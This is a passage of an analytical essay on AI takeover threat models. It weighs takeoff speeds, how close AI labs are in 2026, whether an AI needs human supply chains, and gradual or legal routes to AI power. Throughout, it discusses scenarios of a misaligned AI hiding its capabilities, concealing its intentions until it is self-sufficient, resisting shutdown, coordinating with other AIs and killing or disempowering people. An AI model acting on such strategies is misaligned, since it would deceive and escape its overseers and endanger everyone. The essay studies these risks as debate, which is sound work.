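World output currently doubles about every 25 years, growing roughly 2.8% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. In the smoothest version, output would double in eight years, then four, then two, then one, rising sixteenfold in 15 years. A steeper path could pass the test with a four-year doubling followed immediately by a one-year doubling, five years in total. Bostrom would call that moderate. Christiano calls it slow because the alternative is an economy that goes straight from normal growth to annual doubling. A slow takeoff could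 still be dangerous, since the output might belong to AIs after people had lost control.

Christiano reasons that whenever somebody can build an impressive thing, somebody could probably have built a slightly worse but still valuable version a little earlier. British output rose fairly smoothly through the Industrial Revolution, and ships, computers and chess programs also improved gradually.

Christiano's argument that progress will be gradual doesn't establish how far ahead the leader would be. World output could grow smoothly while one company stayed three years ahead of all the others. To conclude that rivals would stay close, Christiano also needs something like Hanson's claim that advances spread.

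### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky first replies that progress can be smooth on some measure and still feel like a jump. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an AI whose IQ triples every year. Its makers publish a minor paper the year its IQ goes from 5 to 15, and it transforms society the year its IQ goes from 66 to 200.

He also doubts that GDP would work as a warning sign. Regulators can keep useful AI off the market for years, and he seriously suggests that the world could end before self-driving cars go on general sale. A misaligned AI might also hide its strength. Suppose its IQ is 200, doubles every six months, and has to reach 800 before it could win. Its best plan would be to seem weaker than it is for a year, which would look from outside like stagnation followed by FOOM. Neither possibility gives one AI a lead, because a rival's AI could also be improving while GDP stayed flat.

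His other replies deny that progress is smooth. He argues that no slightly worse atomic bomb was in use before the first one, and that the Wright brothers did not succeed by enlarging a plane that couldn't fly. His main example is human evolution. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimps, with no dramatic result, and quadrupled again between chimps and humans, who took over the planet.

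Christiano admits that the chimp example is awkward for his view. He answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimps for science or technology, so it may have left simple and very valuable changes unmade. AI companies look for such changes and make them as soon as they find them. Yudkowsky grants that selecting for general ability should change the curve of progress, but does not accept that this makes gradual progress the most likely outcome. I think most readers would agree that Christiano has the stronger argument, though it only applies to improvements that companies know how to look for.

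The remaining question is whether self-improvement would let one AI get far ahead. Yudkowsky objects that past growth curves reflect what human brains can do in a year, and would not hold for minds running a million times faster. Christiano replies that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it, so the acceleration will also be gradual. A later section covers models of this process.

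### How far ahead the leaders are in 2026

The leading developers' best released models score close together. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second in mid-November. The index combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, against about 62 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 60 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Three weeks earlier, Google's best listed model was eight points behind the leader. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the current index in October, first place on the nine tests was split among six models from five companies.

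User votes also put the leading companies close together. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a public leaderboard on which people choose between the answers of two models. In March, 22 points separated the first company from the fourth on the leaderboard's chess-style rating scale, which implies that voters would prefer the leader to the fourth-placed company only about 53 times in 100.

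Leads have also been short. The research group Epoch AI found that 17 models held first place on its index between February 2024 and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. GPT-4, which led before them, had held first place for 352 days. But a company can stay ahead longer than any one of its models. OpenAI led for a total of 194 days with o1-mini and then o1.

The gap is wider for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI calculated that, averaged over many tests from January to May 2026, they trailed the best closed models by four months, or six on a stricter count. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, put their lag in hacking skills at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an October estimate of six to seven months.

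These figures may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* found them four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, perhaps because their makers tune them more heavily to public questions. In October, Artificial Analysis moved its index towards private tests, and the gap between the best open-weight entry and the leader rose from 3 points to 12. That entry's weights were not yet available, and the best models people could download were 26 points behind.

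No public index covers the models that companies have not released. In November, Mills (2026) reported on warnings from more than two dozen sources in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. According to a Chinese account of that report, IT之家's *消息称OpenAI与Anthropic员工警告：内部AI模型能力过于强大，无法安全发布* (2026), both companies have models far stronger than any they have released and are struggling to establish that those models are safe enough to release. The account adds that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to set out a line of proof for the Riemann hypothesis, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of mathematical proofs. World output was not close to doubling in four years at the time, so Yudkowsky looks right that GDP is a poor guide to what AI can do.

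Since both companies have such models, the report suggests that the two may be far ahead of everyone else, but not that either is far ahead of the other. A company also gains from having its best model to itself. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes the head of OpenAI's coding product, who called Astra probably the company's biggest competitive advantage before its general release and said it had brought some plans forward by six months. Those were product plans, and the speaker had a strong incentive to praise the model.

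Some proposals would limit this advantage. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a new model to help build a stronger one. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026) that the public should also have access to the model for at least 90 days before the company uses it this way.

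### What close rivals do to the four-step argument

If the leaders stay this close, no AI has a very large lead, so the first step of the argument fails and the strike in the last step becomes much riskier. An AI able to defeat people armed with today's tools might still lose to people using another AI almost as capable. Rivals can also give an AI a reason to strike early, as discussed later under bargaining.

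Defenders may also have the better AI for a while. Open-weight models lag behind the best closed models in hacking skills, and AISI describes this lag as preparation time, during which people with access to the closed models can repair weaknesses before the same skills become available without safeguards. That helps against human attackers and AIs running on downloaded weights, but it would not help against a misaligned AI inside a leading company, since that AI might be the strongest one and few defenders outside the company could match it.

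Gradual progress should also mean that AIs with a small chance of taking over exist before AIs with a good chance. If some of the weaker ones tried and failed, people would learn what to guard against. But Harms suggested in the exchange with Collier that a weak AI that understands its position has no reason to try. A weak AI would try only if it overrated its chances, or if it couldn't wait because its makers were about to replace it. Both are more likely when many different AIs exist than when there is only one. It is therefore reasonable to hope for early failures, though gradual progress doesn't guarantee them.

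Shared progress also has a drawback, because no one is in a position to steer the outcome. Astral Codex Ten points out that in a fast takeoff, the first project has complete control and could in principle do everything right. A slow takeoff leaves time to test weaker systems and bring in governments, but the outcome depends on ordinary competition between companies and states.

### When a lead of a few months might be enough

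How much a lead is worth depends on how fast everything is growing. If two actors grow at the same rate and one is ahead by a time *L*, the leader's output exceeds the follower's by a factor of

2^(*L* / *D*)

where *D* is the time it takes output to double. For a lead of four months, this gives:

| Output doubles every | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| 4 years | 6% |
| 1 year | 26% |
| 1 month | 16 times |

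A four-month lead gives little advantage at either of the growth rates in Christiano's test. It would give a large one in an economy that doubled monthly, the rate Yudkowsky took Hanson to be predicting for the next great transition. So Hanson's argument works only if lags are short and also shrink as growth speeds up.

If AI makes research ten times faster for everyone, a follower could make as much progress in about 12 days as it now makes in four months. But followers also have to hire people, raise money and build data centres, and some of that work runs at human speed. If a follower stayed four months behind while research sped up tenfold, the leader would be 40 months ahead at today's pace, roughly the gap between GPT-4 and the best models of mid-2026. This would be more likely if the leading company stopped publishing and kept its best models private. Output and test scores are also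 only rough measures of the ability to win a fight, which could depend on a single invention.

### AIs on the same side

Closely matched AIs protect people only if some of them side with people. They might act together against us, and the convergence that Hanson predicted gives some reason to worry about this. Systems with similar designs and training could end up with similar wrong goals, and copies of one model would have even more in common. In 2008 Yudkowsky listed binding agreements to share the winnings among the things that would leave competitors more equal afterwards. AIs that could make such agreements would have less to fear from one another and less need for human allies. We don't know whether they could, and each would still have to trust the others not to warn us.

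The AIs might not even need an agreement. In Hanson's history, farmers displaced hunters and industry displaced farming without one farmer or factory owner first defeating all the others. The gains spread widely among the newcomers but did little for the hunters. Hanson's picture of AI differs in that the AIs have human owners who grow rich along with them, which protects people for as long as the AIs respect that ownership.

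## The case that an AI would die without human supply chains

Rival AIs and human owners can protect people only if they are strong enough to resist a misaligned AI. According to the supply-chain argument, even an AI with no serious opponent would have a reason to keep people alive, because people keep its machines running.

### The argument step by step

1. AI runs on hardware, and hardware fails.
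2. Repairing and replacing it takes power stations, chip plants, mines, transport and many trades, and people do much of that work.
3. Much of the know-how is unwritten. Workers learn it on the job and pass it on in person.
4. An AI with long-term goals has to keep running to achieve them.
5. So an AI that suddenly killed everyone would defeat its own purpose.

The premises about industry are true today but could stop being true. The argument's opponents already accept the premise about survival, since it is also why they expect a misaligned AI to resist being switched off.

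The argument also assumes that the AI understands how much it depends on people. Its conclusion covers only killing that is sudden and includes the workforce.

### An AI that doesn't know what it depends on

Mark Neyer, who had worked on data-centre reliability at Google, made an early version of the argument in *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"* (2022). It responded to a paper that modelled an AI as an agent deciding what to do with the regions of a simplified universe. In that model extra resources can only help, so a powerful agent takes over the regions where people live unless it values them for their own sake. Neyer pointed out that the agent in the model knows everything, has no body that could break, and owns resources that never decay. He thought these simplifications were harmless individually but together hid the chance of an AI destroying itself by mistake.

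A real AI would have to work out which parts of the world it needs to survive. It needs a power station, for instance, and the power station needs its staff. If the AI counts too many things as necessary, it gives up some resources it could have used, but if it counts too few, it may scrap something it can't live without. Neyer concluded that an AI's safest course might be to look after the people around it.

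He also thought robots would make poor replacements for people. In his experience, getting a robot to reseat optical cables reliably was very hard. A person runs on about 90 watts, heals, and can both unplug a cable and debug a neural network.

Donald Hobson, a commenter on the essay, replied that human labour is not so cheap. People take years to train, need protection from chemicals and radiation, and eat food grown by photosynthesis, which Hobson reckoned is a tenth as efficient as solar panels. Robots could also replace people while taking ten times as long over each job, provided they were reliable and the AI could use them to build better ones. This is a good reply, since replacement workers need only be good enough to do the job, even if people do it better. They would still have to repair things as fast as they broke.

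Neyer had warned that an AI's copy in a second data centre might develop a fault, come to disagree with the original and become a competitor. Hobson also found this inconsistent, asking how an AI could be too nervous to trust an exact copy of itself yet content to rely on people with entirely different goals. The AI researcher Richard Ngo similarly thought that an AI might not fully trust its copies but would trust them far more than anyone else. Neyer's essay gives an AI good reason to be careful about what it destroys, but much less reason to think that people would remain its best partners.

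Later in 2022, Neyer used this argument to estimate the risk from AI in *You are Underestimating The Likelihood That Convergent Instrumental Subgoals Lead to Aligned AGI*, an entry for a prize from the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund. The Fund had estimated a 15% chance that, if AI with general human-level ability arrived by 2070, loss of control over it would wipe out humanity or drastically reduce what humanity could become. Neyer lowered this to 5%. He did not believe anyone could solve the problem of giving AI the right goals, so his hope rested on AI finding people useful. If it did not, he wrote, even 15% was probably too low.

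The reduction looks too large. The Fund's estimate covered a drastic loss of potential as well as extinction, and an AI that kept people alive to repair its hardware could still take away their say over the future. One commenter also argued that the argument holds only if molecular machines, maintenance by robots alone, and organisms bred for maintenance work are all impossible or badly impractical. On that basis, the commenter called 95% confidence in survival very overconfident.

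*Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, apxhard's later version of this case, responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's book by arguing that an AI could never finish listing what it depends on, because every item depends on further items. The AI would start with power and cooling, move on to the factories that make its fans and the equipment that tests its chips, and end up studying who guards a cobalt mine in the Congo. To replace all of this at once, it would have to risk everything on a plan it could not test. A sensible AI would therefore keep people happy and avoid big changes.

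That argument is persuasive against replacing everyone at once. But apxhard also holds that small steps are much safer than large ones, and an AI could replace people in small steps. It could automate one trade, keep the old workers on until the machines had proved reliable, and learn what it depended on as it went. Leaving people in charge is also risky for the AI, because they might start a war that destroys the chip industry or decide to switch the AI off.

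### Why the AI would need to practise

AI Impacts took the argument further by considering how an AI could become confident that it no longer needed anyone. Reading about every trade would not be enough. If the AI killed everyone before trying the work, its survival would depend on untested skills, but trying the work first would risk exposure. The essay argues that people would find it hard to tell whether a superintelligent AI was lying about its goals, but much easier to tell whether it was manufacturing chips or maintaining its own power grid. Better robot hands would not remove the need for practice, since most people have good hands and still take a long time to learn a skilled trade.

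A commenter on the essay's LessWrong version, *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, objected that an AI able to kill everyone at once would already have secured its independence. That doesn't follow, because killing people and running a power grid are different skills. The commenter also argued, more convincingly, that an AI so good at planning would probably foresee the problem and avoid such an obvious mistake. But this supports the essay's conclusion, because an AI that foresaw the problem would put off the killing until it could manage alone.

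Another commenter complained that AI Impacts had overstated the difficulties by never treating them as problems the AI would try to solve. The claim about exposure is the most vulnerable to this objection, because it assumes that an AI running a chip plant would alarm people. Nobody would be alarmed if the plant's owners had asked the AI to run it.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, also concluded that an AI would need to manage without people, but on different grounds. His team examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or a changed climate. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he lists four things the AI would need:

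- extinction as an objective
- control over the physical systems that pose the threat
- the ability to win human help and hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to carry on without people to support it

The AI would need the last of these because some people would survive the collapse of society, and it would have to keep working to reach them. AI Impacts gives a reason why an AI would not want to kill everyone before it was independent of humans, whereas Vermeer gives a reason why it would probably fail. His point therefore applies even to an AI that does not value its own survival, though people would still die before the AI stopped working.

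### What happens during the delay

Building a replacement workforce takes time, and some defenders of the argument rely heavily on that delay. Meanwhile, other developers would keep building AIs with different goals. Some of those AIs might aim to protect people, and others might protect people because they depended on them. An AI that could have acted unopposed earlier might then have to fight AIs as capable as itself.

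The protection lasts only as long as the other AIs also depend on people. *The AI apocalypse myth*, a popular version of the argument, says that AIs would be committing mass suicide by exterminating humanity, and that most AIs would oppose any that tried. A commenter replied that most AIs would have much less reason to object once they all agreed that they could survive without people.

Waiting is also dangerous for the AI, because people could build a rival in the meantime. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that removing people would be easier than guarding against whatever they built next. A later section weighs this reason to attack early against the reasons to wait.

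### Objections and replies

Ngo made the most important objection in a 2022 reply to Neyer. He thought Neyer had a good argument against an AI suddenly killing people, but not against gradually replacing them through automation. Ngo expected automation to happen by default, because people would not be the cheapest workers forever. A misaligned AI would also gain from it, since people with less work would have less power over the future.

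Neyer welcomed the distinction and turned to how gradual the change would be. He wrote that the result might be good if the change took a century and worked by enhancing human biology until people were partly machines. Another commenter asked why an AI should improve people when it could replace them with robots that did its bidding and felt nothing. Neyer's argument doesn't resolve this, because it gives an AI a reason to keep people alive only until something else can do their work.

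A second objection is that the AI could attack before it had a working replacement for human industry, as long as it was confident enough that it could build one before its existing machines wore out. The remaining power would go further if most other users of electricity were gone. A commenter on Neyer's second essay added that an AI could hold spare drives in reserve, and that fans, capacitors and spinning disks tend to fail before the chips, which are the hardest parts to make. AI Impacts would answer that the AI could gain that confidence only through practice. An early attack would therefore be a gamble, though an AI that expected people to shut it down might still take it. A later section covers how long the machines would last and how long rebuilding would take.

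An AI might instead keep the people it needs by persuading or forcing them to work. Ngo noted that many rulers have enslaved people for cheap labour. Neyer replied that this would take a single world government, because any country that stayed free would attack the AI's hardware elsewhere. He added that the Davos meetings seemed to show such a government forming, a claim most readers will find hard to believe. AI Impacts also doubts that an AI could control everyone it needed, because they are spread across the world and would be harder to win over than a small, hand-picked group.

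Both replies assume that the workers would know what they were working for. An AI that had quietly gained control of the right companies could rely on people to keep working for their wages, and would need to persuade very few of them.

Being useful to an AI wouldn't guarantee that people are treated well, either. *The AI apocalypse myth* compares an AI's need for people with people's need for plants and animals, which they take care to keep in good supply. One commenter observed that most of these animals are livestock.

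The argument also fails if the AI's goals don't require it to survive. AI Impacts grants this, but points out that such an AI would have less reason to kill everyone, because the usual explanation is that the AI wants resources and safety for the long term. That is mostly right, but it overlooks goals that an AI could complete in one act, and AIs that expect to be shut down whatever they do and so have no future to protect.

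An AI might also misjudge its own position. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the essay compared this to a nuclear meltdown rather than a nuclear war. In the commenter's example, a successor to ChaosGPT, an AI agent whose user had told it to destroy humanity, plays an evil AI without thinking through the consequences. It seizes enough computing power, communications and electricity to do terrible damage, but later needs a repair and has nobody to make it. The supply-chain argument can't rule this out, because it is about what a well-informed AI would choose. The danger is greatest with systems that are capable enough to cause a disaster but not to see that it would harm them too. Vermeer thinks none of his extinction scenarios could happen by accident, so such a blunder would probably leave survivors.

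A last objection is that years of helpfulness would be weak evidence of what an AI would do once it was independent. An AI that cooperates because it needs people would act much like one that cooperates because it values them. An offer to design self-copying machines for use on Mars, for example, would look the same from either. But the AI that cooperates out of need could keep checking whether it still needed people, and change its behaviour once it didn't. A commenter on *The AI apocalypse myth* compared this to Uber, which needed its drivers to make money but still tried to develop driverless cars, while the drivers kept working for it.

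### Whether, when or how

Given these replies, the supply-chain argument is some evidence about when an AI would kill people and how it would take power, but very little evidence about whether it would do either.

If the argument is right, a well-informed AI that wants to survive has a strong reason to become self-sufficient before killing everyone, which is the condition Cotra set in Planned Obsolescence. This could delay the killing without preventing it. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory's reply to Vermeer, points out that an AI that had permanently escaped human control would not need to hurry, because it would have billions of years to carry out its plans. It could acquire the last of Vermeer's four abilities after taking over.

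If an AI depends on human supply chains, it has reason to avoid any attack that would wreck the power grid or empty the factories, and to prefer forms of takeover that leave people at work. This constraint matters most for fairly weak AIs, which are the most likely to need human workers. That is fortunate if Christiano is right that killing most people would be most useful to a weak AI struggling to win a conflict. He suggested this in a comment on Soares's essay, reasoning that a very powerful AI could keep people harmless with almost no effort. A weak AI could still make threats, and carry some of them out, without killing enough people to stop production.

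The more people an AI needs to keep it running, the more people that dependence protects. In their conversation, Cotra and Lee discussed whether somebody should track the number of people needed. Cotra guessed that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. She thought the danger would change once the number fell to thousands or hundreds, because an AI could then get by with a small group of people it had coerced or who had willingly changed sides.

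| People needed to keep the AI running | What the argument counts against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of millions | Any killing large enough to stop production | Takeover with people kept at work, threats, killing on a smaller scale |
| A few thousand | Killing those few thousand | Killing everyone else |
| None | Nothing | Everything |

Lee doubts that a few thousand people would ever be enough. The jobs that machines can't do are scattered across the world, so an AI that needed a material from a mine in Chile would need somebody at that mine. He expects firms to automate 95% to 99% of many jobs and hire people for the rest. If he is right, an AI could still need people long after machines were doing nearly all the work.

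### When companies do the automating

Neyer suggested a way to tell when the protection was running out. In his first exchange with Ngo, he imagined a sealed data centre where machines repaired everything and needed nothing from outside except discarded electronics for raw material. He wrote that it would be a big red flag if anyone ever built one. His second essay suggested measuring progress towards that point by how often data centres, long-distance optical networks and power plants need a human to step in.

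By that measure people are still essential, but companies are trying to make them less so. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) describes trials of robots that swap network cables, restart servers and reseat components. Two robots have been practising cabling in Iowa since June 2025. They are slower than human technicians and work under supervision, and Meta has conceded internally that robots can't yet handle the dense cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems. The head of one robotics company said the industry had produced many pilots and demonstrations but no proven solution. Even so, a Meta worker thought a successful cable-swapping system could take over up to 80% of the work in some roles.

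Microsoft's *CRAFT* project aims for "self-maintaining datacenters", an aim close to Neyer's red flag. Its robots have removed and replaced every connector on a switch for Nvidia's GB200 chips, and one robot parts tangled cables with a tool modelled on chopsticks. Neyer had found this sort of work hard to automate at Google.

A fully automated data centre has two weaknesses as a warning sign. First, it would be only one part of the supply chain. Even if robots did every repair, the building would still need new chips and electricity from places that people run. Neyer's sealed version avoids this by making its own parts, but nobody is likely to build one until most of the chain is automated, so the warning would come very late. Second, the company responsible would announce it as a success. People would notice, as AI Impacts said they would, but many would treat the news as a reason to buy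 shares rather than as a warning.

Cotra expects chipmakers and their suppliers to race to automate too, as soon as AI can do the work, because they can't build plants fast enough to meet demand. She thinks this would also solve the problem of unwritten know-how, since somebody will train an AI on the work of a skilled technician in Taiwan if automating it is profitable. Lee is less sure that it would be profitable. He thinks chip plants have probably automated most of their routine work already, and that the remaining staff are there for their specialised knowledge and to handle breakdowns, but he accepts that companies will try.

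If they succeed, an AI's dependence on human supply chains would no longer protect people, because machines would do the repairs and AI systems would have learned the know-how on the job. AI Impacts expected a misaligned AI to give itself away by practising such work, but here it would have practised openly, for years, at its owners' request. The AI could have behaved well throughout and planned none of this, and people would still have removed its main reason for keeping them alive, to save money.

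*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that economies and states have served human interests only because they needed people to take part, and that they will have less reason to do so once machines can replace those people. Governments and companies run by humans could stop depending on most of the population, just as an AI could. People could then be disenfranchised in Bales's sense without anyone dying. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that the loss would be permanent only if people also had no realistic way to recover their influence. An AI that still needed human workers would have no reason to prevent this loss of influence, and might well prefer it.

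## The case that an AI could gain power without a sudden seizure

If companies automate chip plants and data centres for their own reasons, an AI that wanted power would benefit from helping them, because people would pay for the machines it needed and it would not have to build them in secret. Writers who accept this disagree about what would happen next. Some expect the AI to turn on people once it could manage without them. Others think it would gain more by continuing to trade. A third group thinks people could lose control of the world even if no AI wanted it, by gradually handing over their work and decisions.

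### Waiting until machines can replace people

*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* (Turchin, 2023) describes an AI takeover that needs neither superintelligence nor molecular machines. Many people doubt that AI could kill everyone because the usual story needs both. In this scenario, an AI first gains control of one country, which it rules through human figureheads. It then has that country build robots that can build more robots. Once the robots can run an economy without people, the AI attacks the rest of the world.

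The AI would build robots before attacking because it would otherwise need people to keep its supply chains running. It could still rule a world with people in it without robots, so it needs a robot economy only if it wants to carry on alone. Turchin thinks the AI would be most vulnerable while that economy was half built, since other countries could still destroy it. He suggests that building it might take about a year, but also that it would have to grow to roughly the size of the world economy. He admits that hiding it could be difficult, and it seems likely to be harder than he suggests. The delay would also give other AIs time to take over other countries.

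In *AI 2027*, the AI has to hide only its intentions. In one of the forecast's two endings, the United States and China keep racing, and the US government uses its most capable AI to industrialise as fast as possible. The AI helps because it wants robots too. People trust it more with every week that passes without treachery. By 2029 they have realised that they are obsolete, although a few industries still sell goods to the robot economy. In 2030 factories and solar panels spread over the prairies and icecaps for about three months, and then the AI kills almost everyone because people are in the way.

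In this scenario, the AI kills people to take the space they occupy, much as Greenblatt expects industry to do. It has already captured the political institutions that might have resisted it, so the killing is not a first strike. The scenario supports the claim that a misaligned AI could cause human extinction, but it counts against the claim that such an AI would have to attack early to protect itself.

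Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the group behind *AI 2027*, described the order of events to Rodriguez, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, in September 2025. A company with superintelligent AI would first pay millions of people to build its factories, and the AI would coach unskilled workers through each step over their phones. The factories would make robots, which would then take over building factories. After that, Kokotajlo said, "whoever controls all the AIs does not need humans".

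Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise a second interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which Kokotajlo recorded in July 2026. He thinks people are more likely than not to lose control if the race continues, because progress would be too fast and the AIs' work too complex for anyone to follow. AI would also command the robot armies, so people would lack the force to take back control. This is Kokotajlo's judgement, not a model's output, and he used it to argue for a verified US-China agreement to slow down.

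Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thinks AIs could gain power without being smarter than people. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, estimates that the computers used to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. That is equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population, and the copies could earn enough to pay for billions more. People would put them to work throughout the economy because it would be profitable. The AIs would mostly behave until they saw a real chance of winning, much as a discontented population avoids hopeless uprisings.

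Karnofsky assumes from the start that the AIs would coordinate against people. His essay therefore shows what a united population of AIs could do, but gives no reason to expect them to unite.

Waiting also has a drawback that these scenarios barely cover. Developers replace their best models every few months, so an AI that started a ten-year plan would probably not be around to finish it. It would have to rely on successors, which might have other goals unless it helped to train them. A slow takeover is therefore more plausible once AIs do most of the research on new AIs.

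### Growing rich within the law

Once people are too weak to threaten an AI, it also has less reason to attack them. Matthew Barnett's case for peaceful coexistence rests partly on this point. *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) proposes giving AIs legal freedoms so that those with their own goals could pursue them openly instead of deceiving us. Barnett has since illustrated this with an AI that wants only paperclips. If it is about as capable as a person, it could be switched off for theft or violence, and would then get no more paperclips. Being able to own property would let it take a job and buy them instead.

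Barnett expects the same logic to hold for AIs far more capable than people. They could become much richer than us by selling their work, without paying for a war. They would also want secure property, since each of them could lose its wealth to a stronger AI. Barnett points out that societies don't seize the savings of everyone over 80, partly because younger people expect to be old one day. AIs will be in a similar position, since newer models will outperform them.

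One critic replied that this blames the law for a problem that comes from conflicting goals. An AI that is allowed to own property but forbidden to harm people still has a reason to harm them secretly if it would profit and doesn't expect to be caught. Barnett accepts that some AIs would break any rule, but thinks good rules would leave most of them with no strong reason to break them. That is plausible while people can catch and punish offenders. If the AIs are much more capable than we are, other AIs will have to do most of the policing, and they would need a reason to do it for us.

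The AIs might not get rich. If anyone can train a rival model, competition could push an AI's pay down to the cost of its electricity and chips. Honest work would then be a poor route to power, and an ambitious AI would have more to gain from breaking the law.

### Making trade worth more than an attack

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that current law pushes people and AIs towards conflict. A company owns its AI and has strong reason to switch it off or retrain it if its goals are even partly wrong. The AI can't own anything or hold anyone to a promise, so it has little to lose by resisting. They describe the result with these illustrative scores.

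| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **The AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, regardless of what the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. A peace treaty would not solve it, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce the treaty.

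Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, which companies already have. People and AIs could then make small, legally enforceable deals, such as trading computing time for a vaccine. In the model, each deal gives both sides a payoff of 3, and an attack ends all future deals. An AI that attacks people who were willing to trade gets a single payoff of 5,000, while 1,667 deals would give it a total of 5,001.

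This works only if the AI cares enough about later deals. Salib and Goldstein say that an AI that valued the future less would generally just need more deals, but sometimes no number would be enough. Suppose each deal is worth 0.1% less to the AI than the one before, because it is impatient or the trade might end. All its future deals together are then worth only 3,000, however long they continue, and attacking is worth more to it.

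The rights mean that attacking is no longer a dominant strategy, but fear could still cause a war. An AI that expects people to attack gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by offering to trade.

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade makes violence less likely among humans. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who were given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But these groups could remain useful to each other. Salib and Goldstein accept that if people had nothing left to offer an AI, its dominant strategy would again be to seize what they own.

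### Why an AI might hire people who are worse at everything

People might still have something to offer after AI can do every job better than they can, because of *comparative advantage*. A worker has a comparative advantage in a job if they give up less by doing it than someone else would. In Salib and Goldstein's example, Alice is a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Alice is faster, but half an hour of her time is worth $500, so she saves $200 by hiring Betty.

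An AI could be in Alice's position. Suppose, with invented figures, that it can use an hour of chip time either to do research worth $100 or to operate a robot that repairs ten servers. A person can repair one server an hour. Each server the AI repairs costs it $10 worth of research, so it gains by hiring a person at any wage below $10 an hour. If it gets better at research, it can afford to pay more.

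That $10 doesn't depend on what a person needs to live on. If the AI's robots learn to repair a hundred servers an hour, the most it will pay falls to $1. A person who needs $5 an hour for food and housing still has a comparative advantage, but can't live on that wage. Plentiful chips would also lower the wage, since the AI would already have done its most valuable research and an extra hour of chip time would be worth less.

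Salib and Goldstein add that the AI's incentives depend on what it is short of. An AI that is short of chips can hire people in exchange for energy, because people don't need chips. An AI that is short of energy would rather do the work itself, because people use energy too and get less done with it. They write that it would then have an incentive to take over the world's power production and let people starve. A shortage of chips could also turn into a shortage of energy once the AI could build its own chip plants.

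A good wage would not make people's property safe, either. Comparative advantage explains why trading is better than doing everything yourself, but it doesn't show that trading is better than taking what the other side owns. In the example, the AI can never gain more than $10 an hour by hiring the person. If the person's land would earn the AI $50 an hour as a site for solar panels, the AI would gain more by taking the land, unless the law or the losses from a fight prevented it.

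### Living on property alone

Assadi (2026), in *The case for AI property rights*, also wants AIs to earn wages and own property, but does not assume AIs will need human workers. People could live entirely on income from land, shares and other property. AIs would leave that property alone because taking it would make everyone else's property less secure.

Assadi compares this with Alaska, where non-federal property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and could easily defeat them in a war. Assadi thinks they don't mainly because everyone else would fear being next, and people who expect to lose their property stop working and investing. If the strongest AIs robbed humans, weaker AIs would worry about their own savings in the same way.

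In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, interviewer Daniel Filan objected that AIs could take property only from those who produced nothing, so an AI that still did useful work would have no reason to worry. Assadi answered that every AI can expect newer models to make it obsolete eventually, which would put it in the same position as the humans. AIs would therefore not want a rule that allowed property to be taken from those who produce nothing.

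This is a good reply to a rule based on usefulness, but AIs could instead choose a rule based on whether someone is human. No AI will ever become human, so robbing people under that rule need not make old AIs less safe. Assadi doubts that AIs would divide the world into humans and AIs, since many of them would belong to organisations that included people. He adds that denying AIs rights would make this division more likely by giving them a shared grievance.

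History partly supports Assadi. Even the Mongols and the conquistadors left the people they conquered some of their property, though they may still have taken most of it. The clearest exception he knows of is 19th-century Tasmania, where colonists destroyed a society that had been isolated for about 12,000 years. He concludes that people are safest if many kinds of AI join the economy gradually. Property rights would not restrain a single AI that could defeat everyone else, but he puts the chance of the kind of runaway improvement that might produce one at only 5% to 10%.

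Salib and Goldstein treat the AIs' goals as fixed, whereas Assadi thinks a right to wages would push companies to solve alignment. A company could recover its training costs only if its AI chose to hand over its earnings. That may be true, but the risk of not recovering those costs would also give companies a strong reason to oppose the right. Assadi works for Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers.

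### Losing influence without an attack

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes how people could lose control without any AI plotting against them or any jump in AI ability. *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a machine-learning conference paper, makes the same argument. People have influence because institutions need them, but they also exert it deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Much of this deliberate influence depends on work too. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and most of them get their money from work. If machines did that work, people would have less to spend, and a strike would achieve nothing.

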